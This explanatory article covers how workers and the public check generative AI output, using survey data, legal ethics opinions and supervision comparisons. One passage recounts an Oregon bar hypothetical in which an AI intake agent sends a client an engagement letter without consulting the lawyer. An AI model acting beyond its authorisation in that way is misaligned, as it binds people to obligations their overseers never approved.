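# How people supervise and check AI output at work and in education

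## What does it mean to check an AI's work, and how is checking measured?

Generative AI systems, such as the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, produce text, code and analysis on request. People use them at work and in education to draft letters, summarise documents, write software, answer patients and prepare lessons. The output sometimes gets a figure wrong, misses the point of the question or includes a hallucination, which is invented content that the AI presents as fact, such as a nonexistent court case. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* that all current models make these mistakes. Employers, schools and AI companies therefore usually tell people to check the output.

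Checking (or reviewing) AI output means taking any step to find out whether it is right and fit for use before relying on it. This includes comparing a draft with what one already knows, opening a cited source, running code or asking a colleague. The checker is often the last person to see the work before it reaches a client, court, patient, pupil or user. An AI error that gets past the checker is an escaped error.

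### The steps of a check

A check has five steps. The person decides to look at the output, inspects it, notices an error if there is one, corrects it, and takes responsibility for the result. Any step can fail even when the earlier ones went well.

In *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time AI saves, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft, a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings. One analyst checks the draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. The faster analyst could truthfully claim to have looked at the draft, but did not compare the figures with anything and so had little chance of noticing that two were wrong.

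Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) make similar distinctions in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, which reviews research relevant to the chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients and staff. They separate skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (comparing it with another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). They also distinguish attempted from successful verification, because a person can check another source and still miss the error. A person can also suspect an answer and use it anyway, or reject it without finding anything wrong with it.

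There is some evidence that people who check are not much more likely to end up with the right answer. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) followed 22 people through four search tasks each, using web search and a chatbot. Across the 88 sessions, the correlation between using at least one verification tactic and ending up with the right answer was 0.03, which is practically zero. The sample is small, and people may check most when a question is hard, which would hide some of the benefit. The result therefore doesn't show that checking is useless, but it does mean that someone's having checked an answer is weak evidence that it is right.

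Unlike the other parts of checking, answering for the result changes nothing in the draft. It determines who is responsible if an error is missed. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its website chatbot, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. Blanchard and colleagues point out that courts have likewise treated invented citations in legal filings as failures of professional verification rather than excusable tool errors.

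### How many errors escape

A short formula connects checking with its consequences:

escaped errors = error rate × (1 − share checked × catch rate when checked)

The result is a rate per piece of output, so multiplying it by the number of drafts gives a count. The catch rate is the share of errors shown to a person that they notice. "When checked" limits the catch rate to output the person inspects.

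Take 1,000 AI drafts, with one error in each wrong draft, under two invented sets of conditions:

| | Weaker AI, more checking | Better AI, less checking |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drafts that are wrong | 5% | 1% |
| Share of drafts checked | 60% | 20% |
| Catch rate when checked | 50% | 30% |
| Wrong drafts | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong drafts that someone checks | 30 | 2 |
| Errors caught | 15 | 0.6 |
| Errors that escape | 35 | 9.4 |
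| Share of all errors caught | 30% | 6% |

Clients are better off with the better AI, because 9.4 errors reach them instead of 35. But the share of errors that people catch has dropped from 30% to 6%, and nearly all of the improvement comes from the model. With the better AI, 10 errors would have reached clients if nobody had checked, and 7 if people had still caught 30%. The drop in checking matters most if the AI is given an unfamiliar kind of task and its error rate rises back to 5%. If people still catch only 6% of errors, 47 of the 50 then reach clients, compared with 35 under the weaker AI.

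For simplicity, the formula assumes that people check wrong drafts as often as right ones and correct every error they notice. Someone with a good sense of where the AI tends to fail will check wrong drafts more often, in which case "share checked" should mean the share of wrong drafts that they check.

Lijo uses a similar formula, in which the escape rate equals the error rate times the chance that checking misses the error, and that chance depends on the time spent checking. If an error takes κ minutes to find on average, then V minutes of checking find it with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), a rule from the mathematics of searching for lost or hidden objects. If κ is five minutes, five minutes of checking would catch 63% of errors and ten minutes would catch 86%. A person's "catch rate when checked" therefore depends partly on how long they look.

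The same model shows why checking less can be reasonable. Suppose a missed error takes ten hours to fix and a caught one takes ten minutes. Someone who knows the AI's true error rate and wants to minimize total time should then check less as the AI improves, and stop checking once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain errors. Until that point, the share of drafts with a missed error stays at 0.85%, because the worker uses the AI's improvement to save time rather than to let fewer errors through. Someone who believes the AI errs a tenth as often as it does will finish sooner but let through up to ten times as many errors. These results are derived for an ideal worker. Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on an AI reviewer and none on people.

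A count of escaped errors also needs a baseline, since people make mistakes without AI too. Lijo proposes reporting "excess" escapes, meaning the share of finished work that contains a defect when people use AI, minus the share when they do not. The difference can be negative if the tool catches more of the worker's own mistakes than it adds.

### Automation bias, complacency and overreliance

The usual vocabulary for checking AI comes from psychologists and engineers who studied people supervising machines decades before chatbots existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial process plants, with examples from aircraft flight decks. Designers there install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is working. Bainbridge observed that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has run acceptably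 for a long time. Requiring them to keep a written log is a classic remedy, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. This reduced monitoring of a machine that usually works is called automation complacency.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice over other evidence, including one's own judgment. It can lead a person to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission). In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on automation bias and complacency and found both in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. These findings are a good reason to look for the same effects in people who read AI drafts, but they do not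 show that the effects occur there, because the evidence comes from automated systems and decision aids from before 2010.

Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong. It can result from complacency, when a person doesn't check the output properly, or from automation bias, when they see contrary evidence but side with the AI anyway. Even a diligent reader may accept a mistake because they don't know enough to spot it.

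Researchers define overreliance in different ways. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, count any acceptance of an incorrect recommendation as overreliance. They also quote a narrower definition, which applies only if the person could have chosen better alone, and so would exclude a novice who had no way of knowing the recommendation was wrong.

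People can also rely on AI too little. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines under-reliance as rejecting correct AI advice, and reserves "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. A reader who rejects every draft has a perfect catch rate but gets no use out of the AI, so a catch rate means little without knowing roughly how much good work the person also rejected.

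### Four kinds of evidence

No single method measures every term of the formula. Researchers ask people about their checking, look at usage records, plant errors to see who notices, or study errors that surfaced later.

Asking people about their checking is the cheapest and most obvious way to measure it. Kelley and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 about whether, why and how they check, and remarked that little research exists on checking in everyday settings. Surveys can record things that logs can't, such as a person's reasons or a check done entirely in their head. But people feel they ought to check, and the Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* (2025), a survey about online news, warns that respondents may overestimate both how often and how thoroughly they do it.

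*Corroborating students' self-reports of source evaluation* (2018), a study from before the chatbot era, compared how students said they usually evaluate sources with logs of what they did while researching a social science question. It found limited correspondence between the two. The logged behaviour did correspond to the reasons students gave, right after the task, for trusting one source over another. Asking people about work they have just finished is therefore probably a better guide to how they check than asking about their habits. Neither kind of question can measure the share of errors people catch, because people cannot report errors they never noticed.

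Usage logs show what people did in an AI product, so they avoid relying on people's memories of their own behaviour, which can be flattering. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used automated classifiers to look for 11 behaviours, including fact-checking, in 9,830 conversations with Claude, the company's AI model, from one week in January 2026. Users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts in the conversation when Claude had produced something like a document or a piece of code. Polished work may have made them less careful. But they may also have been doing tasks where facts mattered less, or have checked the work outside the conversation by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. Anthropic says it cannot observe such outside checks or those people make mentally.

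Researchers who use logs may also treat a visible action, such as editing, as a stand-in for checking. Editing is a poor measure because a doctor may read every line of an AI-drafted message, find it correct and send it unchanged, while another may rewrite the greeting and miss a wrong dose. Clicks on sources are a somewhat better measure. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study of several chatbots in which people hovered over or clicked the cited references less than 25% of the time on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. A click does not prove that anyone read the source, and someone who already knows the answer has no need to click. Still, with rates this low, these users probably did not normally check answers by opening the cited sources.

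Averages can also mislead. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment with six questions, 82 participants consulted sources outside the AI for every question and 63 did so for none. Together, these two groups checked 57% of the time, but nobody in either group checked at that rate. The formula would still give the right total of escaped errors if both groups were equally good at spotting errors, but a client depends on one person, who may check everything or nothing.

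Planted-error experiments measure the catch rate directly, because the researchers know how many errors there are. Liu and colleagues gave 77 participants a chatbot with plausible misinformation inserted into it. Participants ranked items for a survival scenario, summarised an article and planned a trip, so they had to judge the AI's claims by common sense, by a given text or by searching online. The researchers scored how much of the misinformation ended up in the final answers, and logged clicks, scrolling and pasting. People who adopted more of the misinformation tended to skip the task details at the start and paste whole sections. Some hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, but still adopted the false claim.

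Such experiments differ from ordinary work. These participants were mostly students who had a time limit and were told to use the AI, and their trip plan was not for a real client. The errors were also far more frequent than they would be with a good system. Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it, so people may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare than they did in these experiments. But people may read more carefully than paid volunteers when their own name is on the document. It is unclear which effect is larger.

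*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that simply counting how often participants accept an AI's answer does not separate those who relied on it from those who already thought the same. To address this, researchers can collect each participant's answer before showing the AI's. They can then count how often people switch, or compute a "weight of advice", which is how far someone moves toward the AI's estimate as a fraction of the original gap. Someone who estimates 100, sees the AI's estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has moved half the way, for a weight of 0.5.

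Most experiments measure whether people rely on AI output, but not whether they check it. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues classify examine reliance, while six examine verification and two examine skepticism. When a study records only final answers, researchers can't tell whether people who accepted an error never checked or checked and missed it. The difference matters because people who don't check need a reason to, while people who miss errors need a better way of checking.

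Errors found later come from real work with real stakes. For example, public databases of court cases involving hallucinated material show that such errors escape trained professionals. The databases don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many false citations they removed in time. The errors that surface are also the easy ones to find. Opposing counsel can discover in minutes that a case does not exist, but nobody may ever notice a slightly wrong summary of a real case. In 1983, Bainbridge made the same complaint about records of design errors and added that people may disagree about where an error came from.

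A blind audit is a systematic way to find errors after work is finished. Lijo recommends that an independent person inspect work from people who used AI and people who did not, without knowing which is which. This directly measures the errors that earlier checks missed, but it takes a lot of work when errors are rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.85% of an AI's drafts are wrong, an auditor would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. Auditors also miss errors, so the true rate may be higher than even a careful audit suggests.

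## What do comparisons with interns and assistants tell people to do?

Instructions to check AI output rarely specify how much checking is enough. To help people judge how closely to oversee an AI, employers, professional bodies and AI companies often offer a supervision model, which is a familiar working relationship such as that between a senior lawyer and an assistant. The table describes how the most common of these relationships normally work. All are between people except the one in the last row, which is between an editor and a machine.

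| Comparison | Who uses it | Checking it implies | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Management writers, employers | Read everything and confirm the facts before anyone else sees it | The supervisor |
| Junior associate | Law firms | Read the whole draft and open the sources that matter most | The senior lawyer, and to some extent the associate |
| Research or teaching assistant | Universities and schools | Redo or re-mark a sample | The author or teacher |
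| Outside contractor | Bar associations | Vet the firm, then inspect what it delivers | The buyer to its own clients, the contractor to the buyer |
| Co-pilot | Software companies | Monitor continuously, in both directions | The captain |
| Machine translation with an editor | Translation agencies | Compare the text with the original | The agency |

The intern comparison caught on early. In *On-boarding your AI Intern* (2023), Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the University of Pennsylvania, encouraged readers to get to know a chatbot much as they would a new intern. In *Generative AI for Economic Research*, Korinek (2023) recommended language models to economists as research assistants and tutors. Neither comparison settles how much to check, because supervisors check people less as they get to know them. A supervisor may read an intern's first memo line by line and skim the tenth,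 so someone who thinks of a chatbot as an intern still has to decide whether to treat its output like the first memo or the tenth.

A junior associate is a lawyer in the first years of practice and can lose their licence. A partner can usually assume that the associate has read the cases cited in a draft, but can't safely assume the same of a chatbot.

GitHub named its coding assistant Copilot in 2021, and GitHub's owner, Microsoft, later used the name for office software. On an airliner, one pilot flies while the other monitors, and both are qualified to do either job, so the name suggests two equals who check each other. But someone who mostly watches the software is closer to Bainbridge's plant operator, who monitors poorly because the system usually runs well.

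Translators have the most exact model for checking machine output. The international standard ISO 18587 (2017) distinguishes full post-editing, which should make a machine translation comparable to a human one, from light post-editing, which should only make it comprehensible. Its requirements are for full post-editing. Under guidelines from TAUS, a translation industry body, even light post-editors should make sure no information is missing or added, but they can leave clumsy style alone. A company might order light post-editing for internal emails and full post-editing for a safety manual.

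Like post-editors, other professions could decide how thoroughly to check a text based on how it will be used, and give up polish before accuracy. Post-editors can find errors by comparing the translation with the original, and someone checking an AI summary of a report can do the same. But someone checking an AI's answer to a research question has to find the evidence first, which takes much longer.

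### What Formal Opinion 512 requires

Lawyers have developed the comparison with assistants in unusual detail because their professional rules already cover how to supervise assistants. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules, which US states adapt and enforce. Its ethics committee issues opinions on how to apply them, including Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI, from July 2024.

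The committee derived the duty to check mainly from Rule 1.1, on competence, rather than from the rule on assistants. A lawyer who relies on AI output without an "appropriate degree of independent verification or review" could violate Rule 1.1. The committee said the appropriate amount of review depends on the generative AI tool and the specific task.

The committee gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer has already tested the tool by reading a smaller set of contracts and finding its summaries accurate, they do not necessarily have to read all the rest. A professor might supervise a research assistant in a similar way.

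The committee did not say how large the smaller set should be, but its size determines how much the test can show. Suppose a lawyer has 500 contracts, picks 20 at random and finds all 20 summaries correct. The lawyer can be 95% confident that the tool's error rate is below about 14%, but at that rate about 67 of the other 480 summaries could still be wrong. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 correct summaries in a row. A small test can reveal a bad tool, but it can't show that a tool is reliable enough to use unchecked when a single missed clause would do serious harm.

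The committee also wrote that tools designed for legal work may need less review, particularly if the lawyer has good experience with them. That is reasonable if the lawyer has looked for errors while using them, but the label "legal" alone is weak evidence that a tool needs less review. *Synthetic Thought* (Lawrence, 2025), a student article on legal ethics, cites Stanford research in which research tools from Lexis and Westlaw still hallucinated, though substantially less than general-purpose models.

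For some work, the committee did not allow lighter review. Before submitting anything to a court, lawyers must review the AI's output, including the analysis and citations, and correct errors. They also may not rely on AI alone to advise clients or negotiate claims. Whatever level of review a lawyer chooses, the lawyer "is fully responsible for the work on behalf of the client", so a lawyer who has grounds to check less still bears the risk of misjudging them.

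The committee and the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) both allow lawyers who bill by the hour to charge for the time they spend reviewing an AI draft. Lawyers who charge a flat fee earn nothing extra for that time.

### Is AI an "assistant" under Rule 5.3?

Rule 5.3 covers nonlawyers who work for lawyers, such as paralegals. The Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* requires a lawyer with direct authority over a nonlawyer to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that "the person's conduct" is compatible with the lawyer's own obligations. In 2012, the ABA changed the last word of its rule's title from "Assistants" to "Assistance", and some lawyers think the rule has covered software since then.

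vLex's *Do Lawyers Have a Duty to Supervise Legal AI?*, a page from a company that sells a legal AI product, takes this view. Lawrence agrees that the broader word covers nonhuman help, but points out that the ABA wasn't thinking of AI. It wanted to emphasise that lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that all nonlawyers who assist them act properly.

The ABA's main concern was outsourcing. According to the ABA Journal's *Changes to Model Ethics Rules Clarify Lawyers' Obligations When Using Outsourcing*, the 2012 outsourcing revisions changed the commentary but not the rules' binding text. The new commentary to Rule 5.3 also covers some technology, because its examples of outside help include an internet service that stores client information. The law blog MyShingle (2011) had opposed this while the ABA was still taking comments, arguing that passive cloud services did not need the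 same oversight as human helpers and that lawyers had long relied on banks and phones.

The new title has probably mattered less than vLex suggests. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistants* (2016) keeps the old title and imposes almost the same duty.

In Formal Opinion 512, the committee applied Rule 5.3 to the people who use AI. Managing lawyers must set clear policies on its use, and supervisors must make sure that staff are trained in it. These passages concern the staff who use AI, although vLex quotes them in support of a duty to supervise the AI itself. In earlier opinions about outsourcing, the committee advised lawyers to look into a vendor's references, security policies, hiring practices and confidentiality terms, and Formal Opinion 512 extends the same concepts to AI providers.

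The contractor model treats AI as an outsourced service. Thomson Reuters' *Legal Outsourcing and the New Amendments to the ABA Model Rules* explains that lawyers still have a duty to monitor outsourced services when they cannot supervise them directly. Vetting a provider helps to protect client data and exclude poor products. But it can't establish whether a particular citation is real, so the lawyer still has to do the review that Rule 1.1 requires.

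In *Legal Ethics and Practical Considerations for Business Lawyers Using AI*, a report on an ABA panel, Ly writes that AI "is viewed as a nonlawyer assistant" and that a lawyer who directs its use therefore has supervisory duties.

The disagreement has some practical consequences. If Rule 5.3 were the only relevant rule, treating AI as an assistant could make lawyers less answerable for its errors. The rule asks for reasonable efforts, and it makes a lawyer answer for an assistant's misconduct only in certain cases, such as when the lawyer ordered it or knowingly ratified it. A lawyer who unwittingly passes on an invented case has not knowingly ratified anything. But the duties of competence and candour to the court also apply to a lawyer's work, whoever or whatever drafted it.

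### What state bars ask for

The Florida Bar made the comparison directly in January 2024, half a year before the ABA's opinion. LawNext's *Florida Bar Ethics Opinion OKs Lawyers' Use of Generative AI* (2024) quotes the Bar's warning that AI can get lawyers into much the same trouble as "inexperienced or overconfident nonlawyer assistants". Lawyers must review AI work as they would a paralegal's. This rule is easy to remember and apply, but firms vary in how carefully they review paralegals' work.

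The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) covers chatbots that talk to prospective clients, including those that use AI agents, which can act without an instruction for each step. In one example, an agent with the goal of signing up a client sends an engagement letter without consulting the lawyer. The recipient might reasonably conclude that they now have a lawyer, and in Oregon that reasonable belief can be enough to create a lawyer-client relationship, which proofreading the letter afterwards would not undo.

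NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) says that Oregon applies Rule 5.3 to the company providing the chatbot and does not treat the agent as an "assistant". The practical advice is still similar to advice on supervising a new receptionist. Lawyers should review all of the chatbot's communications so they can correct misstatements promptly, and it would be "prudent" to require a lawyer's approval for its autonomous actions. Trained staff may do some of the review, such as working out whether a conversation has created a lawyer-client relationship.

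California reaches a similar result through the duty of competence. A footnote in the State Bar's guidance says this duty requires lawyers to supervise "technological agents", and that "supervise" has its ordinary meaning unless the guidance is referring to the formal supervision rules. This avoids the question of whether software can be an assistant. The more autonomy a system has, the more oversight the lawyer must arrange. Lawyers must not let AI file documents or communicate with a court on its own.

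California also seems stricter than the ABA about sampling. Its guidance makes lawyers responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings", whereas the ABA's committee would let a lawyer leave some contract summaries unread after a successful test. The two may be compatible if approving a batch based on a sample counts as review, but California's guidance doesn't say so. It does tell lawyers to reassess a system periodically and when they use it for a new kind of task. Updates can change how a system behaves, so a test of an earlier version is a poor reason to skip checks on the current one.

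The California Legislature has now put part of this into law. Its *Senate Bill No. 574* (2026), which the governor approved on September 30, prohibits attorneys from delegating the practice of law to generative AI. Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?*, a law firm's summary of the bill as it went to the governor, adds that lawyers must take "reasonable steps" to verify all AI-generated material. How much checking that requires will depend largely on what courts consider reasonable.

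AI agents also change what people have to supervise. National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026) argues that lawyers must control what an AI is allowed to do as well as check what it wrote. Employers make the same distinction with people. A trainee, for example, may be allowed to draft a payment but not have the password to send it. For actions that are hard to reverse, such limits are more dependable than a later review.

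### How AI developers describe the role

AI companies also describe the working relationship in documents that set out how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution (2026) calls Claude a "collaborator", though it says the word can suggest more shared ownership than Claude generally has. It compares Claude with an employee in several places and asks it to consider what a conscientious professional would do in its position. The standards it lists include doing careful work even if nobody will check it, and being honest about mistakes and about how confident it is. It also says Claude may have to take active steps so that people can oversee its fast, highly skilled work.

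OpenAI's Model Spec calls the model "the assistant" and ranks OpenAI's rules above instructions from developers and users. The assistant should express uncertainty when this would affect what the user does, and should take care with actions whose side effects are hard to reverse. OpenAI's terms of use require the customer to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review as appropriate, before using or sharing it.

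So both companies assume that a person is available to answer questions, notice warnings and make the final decision. Anthropic also plans for the case where that person doesn't check. But these documents describe what the companies are aiming for, so a reviewer shouldn't check less on the assumption that a model will flag its doubts, unless they have seen it do so reliably.

Job titles such as "assistant" and "collaborator" reveal little about how often a person gets to intervene. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, instead classify agents by the role left to the user:

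- **Operator:** the user directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
- **Collaborator:** the user and agent plan and work together, and the user can take over at any point.
- **Consultant:** the agent leads, and asks for the user's expertise and preferences.
- **Approver:** the agent works alone and turns to the user only in set circumstances, such as a risky step.
- **Observer:** the agent works without involving the user, who can watch and stop it.

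Users of the same model can have any of these roles, because the developer decides how much autonomy to allow. A lawyer who asks for one paragraph at a time is an operator and sees everything. If the same lawyer has an agent assemble a whole filing and only confirms its submission, they are an approver and may never see most of the choices behind the document. Oregon's advice on autonomous actions would make lawyers at least approvers, and California rules out the observer's role for court filings.

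Approving an agent's request is a limited check because the approver sees only what the agent submits. An earlier error can go unnoticed unless it is visible in the final request. Software developers face this problem daily when coding agents ask for permission to run commands.

### Does the comparison hold up?

Supervisors of human staff rely on more than reading the work. They know that someone who handled a difficult contract can probably handle an easy one. They notice when a junior hesitates, asks an odd question or hands in an obviously rushed section. They explain a mistake once and expect not to see it again. The junior also checks their own work before handing it in, because their reputation depends on it.

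Much of this fails with AI. A model can do a hard task well and then get something simple wrong, so success on one task is a weaker guide to the next than it would be with a person. Its errors are often as fluently written as its correct answers, and the State Bar of California warns that AI's confident, humanlike manner can encourage people to rely on it. A correction in one conversation may not carry over to another. A model also cannot lose a licence or a job. vLex mentions a Colorado lawyer who filed AI-invented cases and lied to the court by saying an intern had done the research, but a real intern could have been asked what happened and faced consequences.

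Lawrence goes further and doubts that "supervision" is the right word, because a lawyer who can't guide the AI's reasoning or find out why it made an error is only vetting the results afterwards. Lawrence likens this to rolling dice and fact-checking the outcome. The recommendation is that lawyers focus on learning *when* to use AI, always check its output, and go back to ordinary search if checking is too much trouble.

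The dice comparison is now too pessimistic. Lawrence supports it with a 2023 study in which models hallucinated on 69% to 88% of legal queries, and current models are far better. Lawyers can also guide an AI's work by giving it sources, correcting a plan or asking for a revision. The point about vetting afterwards is stronger, because a person who sees only the finished product lacks most of the cues a supervisor would normally have.

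vLex argues that AI is actually *easier* to supervise than people. Firms can configure it to protect confidential information, it has no moods, it keeps a record of every interaction, and it can link each citation to its source. The links are a real advantage, since they cut the cost of a check from minutes to seconds. The record is useful too, but vLex also claims that AI platforms can always explain their reasoning, which is doubtful. A log can establish which documents a system opened. An explanation that the system writes is more output, and may itself be wrong.

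The intern comparison can also mislead because interns usually know less than their supervisors, who can spot many errors from experience. AI increasingly does work that its user couldn't do, such as writing code for someone who doesn't program. That user is more like a surgeon's patient than an intern's manager. They can ask for a second opinion or test the result, but reading it carefully won't help much.

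The comparison is still useful because it gives people a duty they already recognise and a standard of care that others can hold them to. A lawyer who would never file a paralegal's draft unread has no good excuse for filing a chatbot's draft unread. The comparison also makes clear that people remain responsible for work they delegate. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules* takes this view, arguing that AI creates no new ethical duties and only puts existing ones in a new setting.

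Comparing AI to an intern or assistant works best as a minimum standard for supervision. The comparison gives people a good reason to review the work and take responsibility for the result, but it is a poor guide to where the errors will be or when it is safe to stop checking. Translators' habit of comparing a text with its source and the ABA's idea of testing a tool on known cases are more useful for those questions, because neither depends on the AI failing the way a person would.

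### Do labels change how people behave?

If these comparisons affect checking, calling the same system an "intern" or an "expert" should change how many errors people catch. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) came close to testing this. In the study, 260 people used a conversational agent that was secretly operated by a human. The researchers varied the metaphor used to introduce the agent, and the operators did not know which one each participant had seen. People rated the agent more highly after a metaphor that suggested low competence, probably because it then exceeded their expectations. In a separate study, metaphors that suggested high competence made people more eager to try a system.

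Calling an AI an "intern" may make people suspicious of it at first, but an "intern" that writes like a professional could also impress its supervisor more than an AI "expert" would. The study measured usability, willingness to cooperate and intention to use the agent, so its results don't show whether people would have checked the agent's work less.

The choice between more neutral terms also matters. In *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* (2022), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues ran two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, and found that the term used affected how complex people thought a system was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it.

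Labels can also shift blame. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, described the AI behind an artwork as either a tool or an agent. Participants given the agent description assigned less responsibility to the artist who used the AI and more to the technologist who developed it. They were judging other people, so someone whose own name is on a document may feel differently. But an employer who wants staff to feel answerable for AI output has some reason to call the AI a "tool" rather than a "colleague".

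None of these three papers measured what share of errors people caught. Researchers could test this directly by giving everyone the same drafts with planted errors, changing only the label, and counting how many errors people found and how much correct work they rejected.

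## How much checking do office workers and the public do?

The strongest evidence on how workers treat AI output comes from a US survey in July 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed adults about ten common tasks, such as analysing data, reading work documents and maintaining records. For each task they did with AI, workers said how much they edited the output. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that they used 66% of outputs with minor edits at most, including 6% with no changes. They revised 27% more extensively, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%.

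The sample is better than most because Ipsos recruits its panel from randomly chosen addresses, so people can't sign themselves up. Ipsos (2026) puts the margin of error at three percentage points for the whole sample, but the margin is larger for AI users alone. In Epoch AI's *Employer provided AI by occupation*, which draws on the same survey, only 469 of 1,103 valid respondents had used AI for work in the past week.

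Epoch's percentages are shares of tasks, not of people or documents. Someone who analyses 50 spreadsheets a week with AI counts the same for that task as someone who analyses one. If frequent users edit less, the share of AI-assisted documents that go out with little or no editing is higher than 66%.

The 66% could reflect excellent checking or almost none, because editing is a poor measure of checking. If one output in ten had a serious flaw, a worker who caught every flaw would still have no reason to edit the other nine heavily. Epoch AI cautions that the amount of editing does not directly measure quality, and it found no consistent relationship between editing and time saved.

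The survey gives some clues about how much of the output people read. Workers left few outputs untouched, so they probably at least opened most of them. They substantially revised roughly three in ten, which is hard to do without reading. Most outputs received only a "minor edit", which could mean correcting a figure or just changing the greeting.

### What do people say about checking?

Kelley and colleagues, who work at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, asked directly about checking. They surveyed the general public in May 2025, so many of the answers concern personal use. Of the 1,503 respondents, 70% thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% thought it never does.

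An open question about whether, why and how people check AI output received 890 usable answers. About 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said "always" and 28% who said yes without saying how often. Another 24% said they check rarely or never. These are percentages of those who answered. The 669 people who said they check at least sometimes are only 45% of the full sample, largely because many of the others don't use generative AI.

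People also use the word "always" loosely. One respondent wrote "I always check if I'm not sure", and added that they might not double-check a subject they know well. Another said company policy required them to check every response, then described using a second tool to check those that seemed suspect. Both might well tick "always" on a multiple-choice form.

Many people check just in case, or because they have seen the AI make mistakes, such as giving references that didn't exist. Others check when the topic is important, or because an error would embarrass them in front of colleagues or clients. Among those who don't check, some use AI only for entertainment, and some say checking would use up the time the tool is meant to save. Others trust the AI, including a few who checked at first and stopped after it had seemed reliable for a while.

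The most common method, mentioned by 25%, was to compare the answer with another source. People searched the web, opened the links the AI had given, asked a different AI or consulted an expert. Knowledge workers described similar methods in a survey by Lee and colleagues (2025), which Kelley and colleagues cite. The question was open-ended, so the 25% includes only people who thought to mention comparing sources, and more would probably have ticked it on a list. People also checked grammar, tone and whether the AI had understood the question.

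About 11% said they check when an answer looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they already know. This saves a lot of time but catches only errors that look wrong. If half of an AI's mistakes look normal, someone who investigates only odd-looking answers will miss at least half of all mistakes, however thorough each investigation is. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who wait for something suspicious may skip checking when the only errors are hard to spot. An invented court case, for example, can have an ordinary name and citation.

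The researchers also showed people sample notices and let them highlight the phrases they found helpful or unhelpful. "Verify the results" received about four favourable marks for every unfavourable one, compared with about 1.5 for "AI can make mistakes". Most respondents already knew that AI makes mistakes, so they learned little from a general warning. Some wanted to know how to check quickly, how often the AI is wrong and which subjects it handles best. The exercise measured only which phrases people found helpful, and a warning they find unhelpful might still prompt them to check.

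### Have two-thirds of employees used AI output without evaluating it?

A less reassuring figure comes from KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, the report of a study that Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) led at the University of Melbourne. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including over 32,000 workers. Of the employees who used AI at work, 66% had relied on its output without evaluating the information. (Epoch's figure is also 66%, but this is a coincidence, because Epoch measured how much workers edited.)

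The 66% includes every employee who did not answer "never" when asked how often they had relied on AI output without evaluating it. Someone who had done so once, for a meeting title, would be included. Of those surveyed, 34% answered never, 24% rarely, and 42% sometimes, often or very often. From the same answers, KPMG could have reported that 58% of employees rarely or never rely on AI output without evaluating it.

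The study also includes questions about good habits, such as checking accuracy before using an output and considering a tool's limitations before making a decision. For each habit, between 46% and 56% of employees who use AI said they followed it most of the time or always, and only 4% to 7% said they never did.

More than half of employees in the global sample (56%) said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, including 31% who had done so at least sometimes. People can report only the mistakes they know about, so the true share is probably higher. A low rate of reported mistakes can also mean that people check less. In KPMG's *Trust in AI global insights 2025 Australia snapshot* (2025), Australian employees were less likely than the global sample to have relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy (57%), but slightly more likely to have made mistakes because of AI (59%).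 They may make more mistakes, or they may find more because they check more.

Gillespie and colleagues kept the survey anonymous, but they expect people still underreported careless use because it reflects badly on them. The answers are also almost two years old. AI has improved a lot since then, and people may have changed how much they check.

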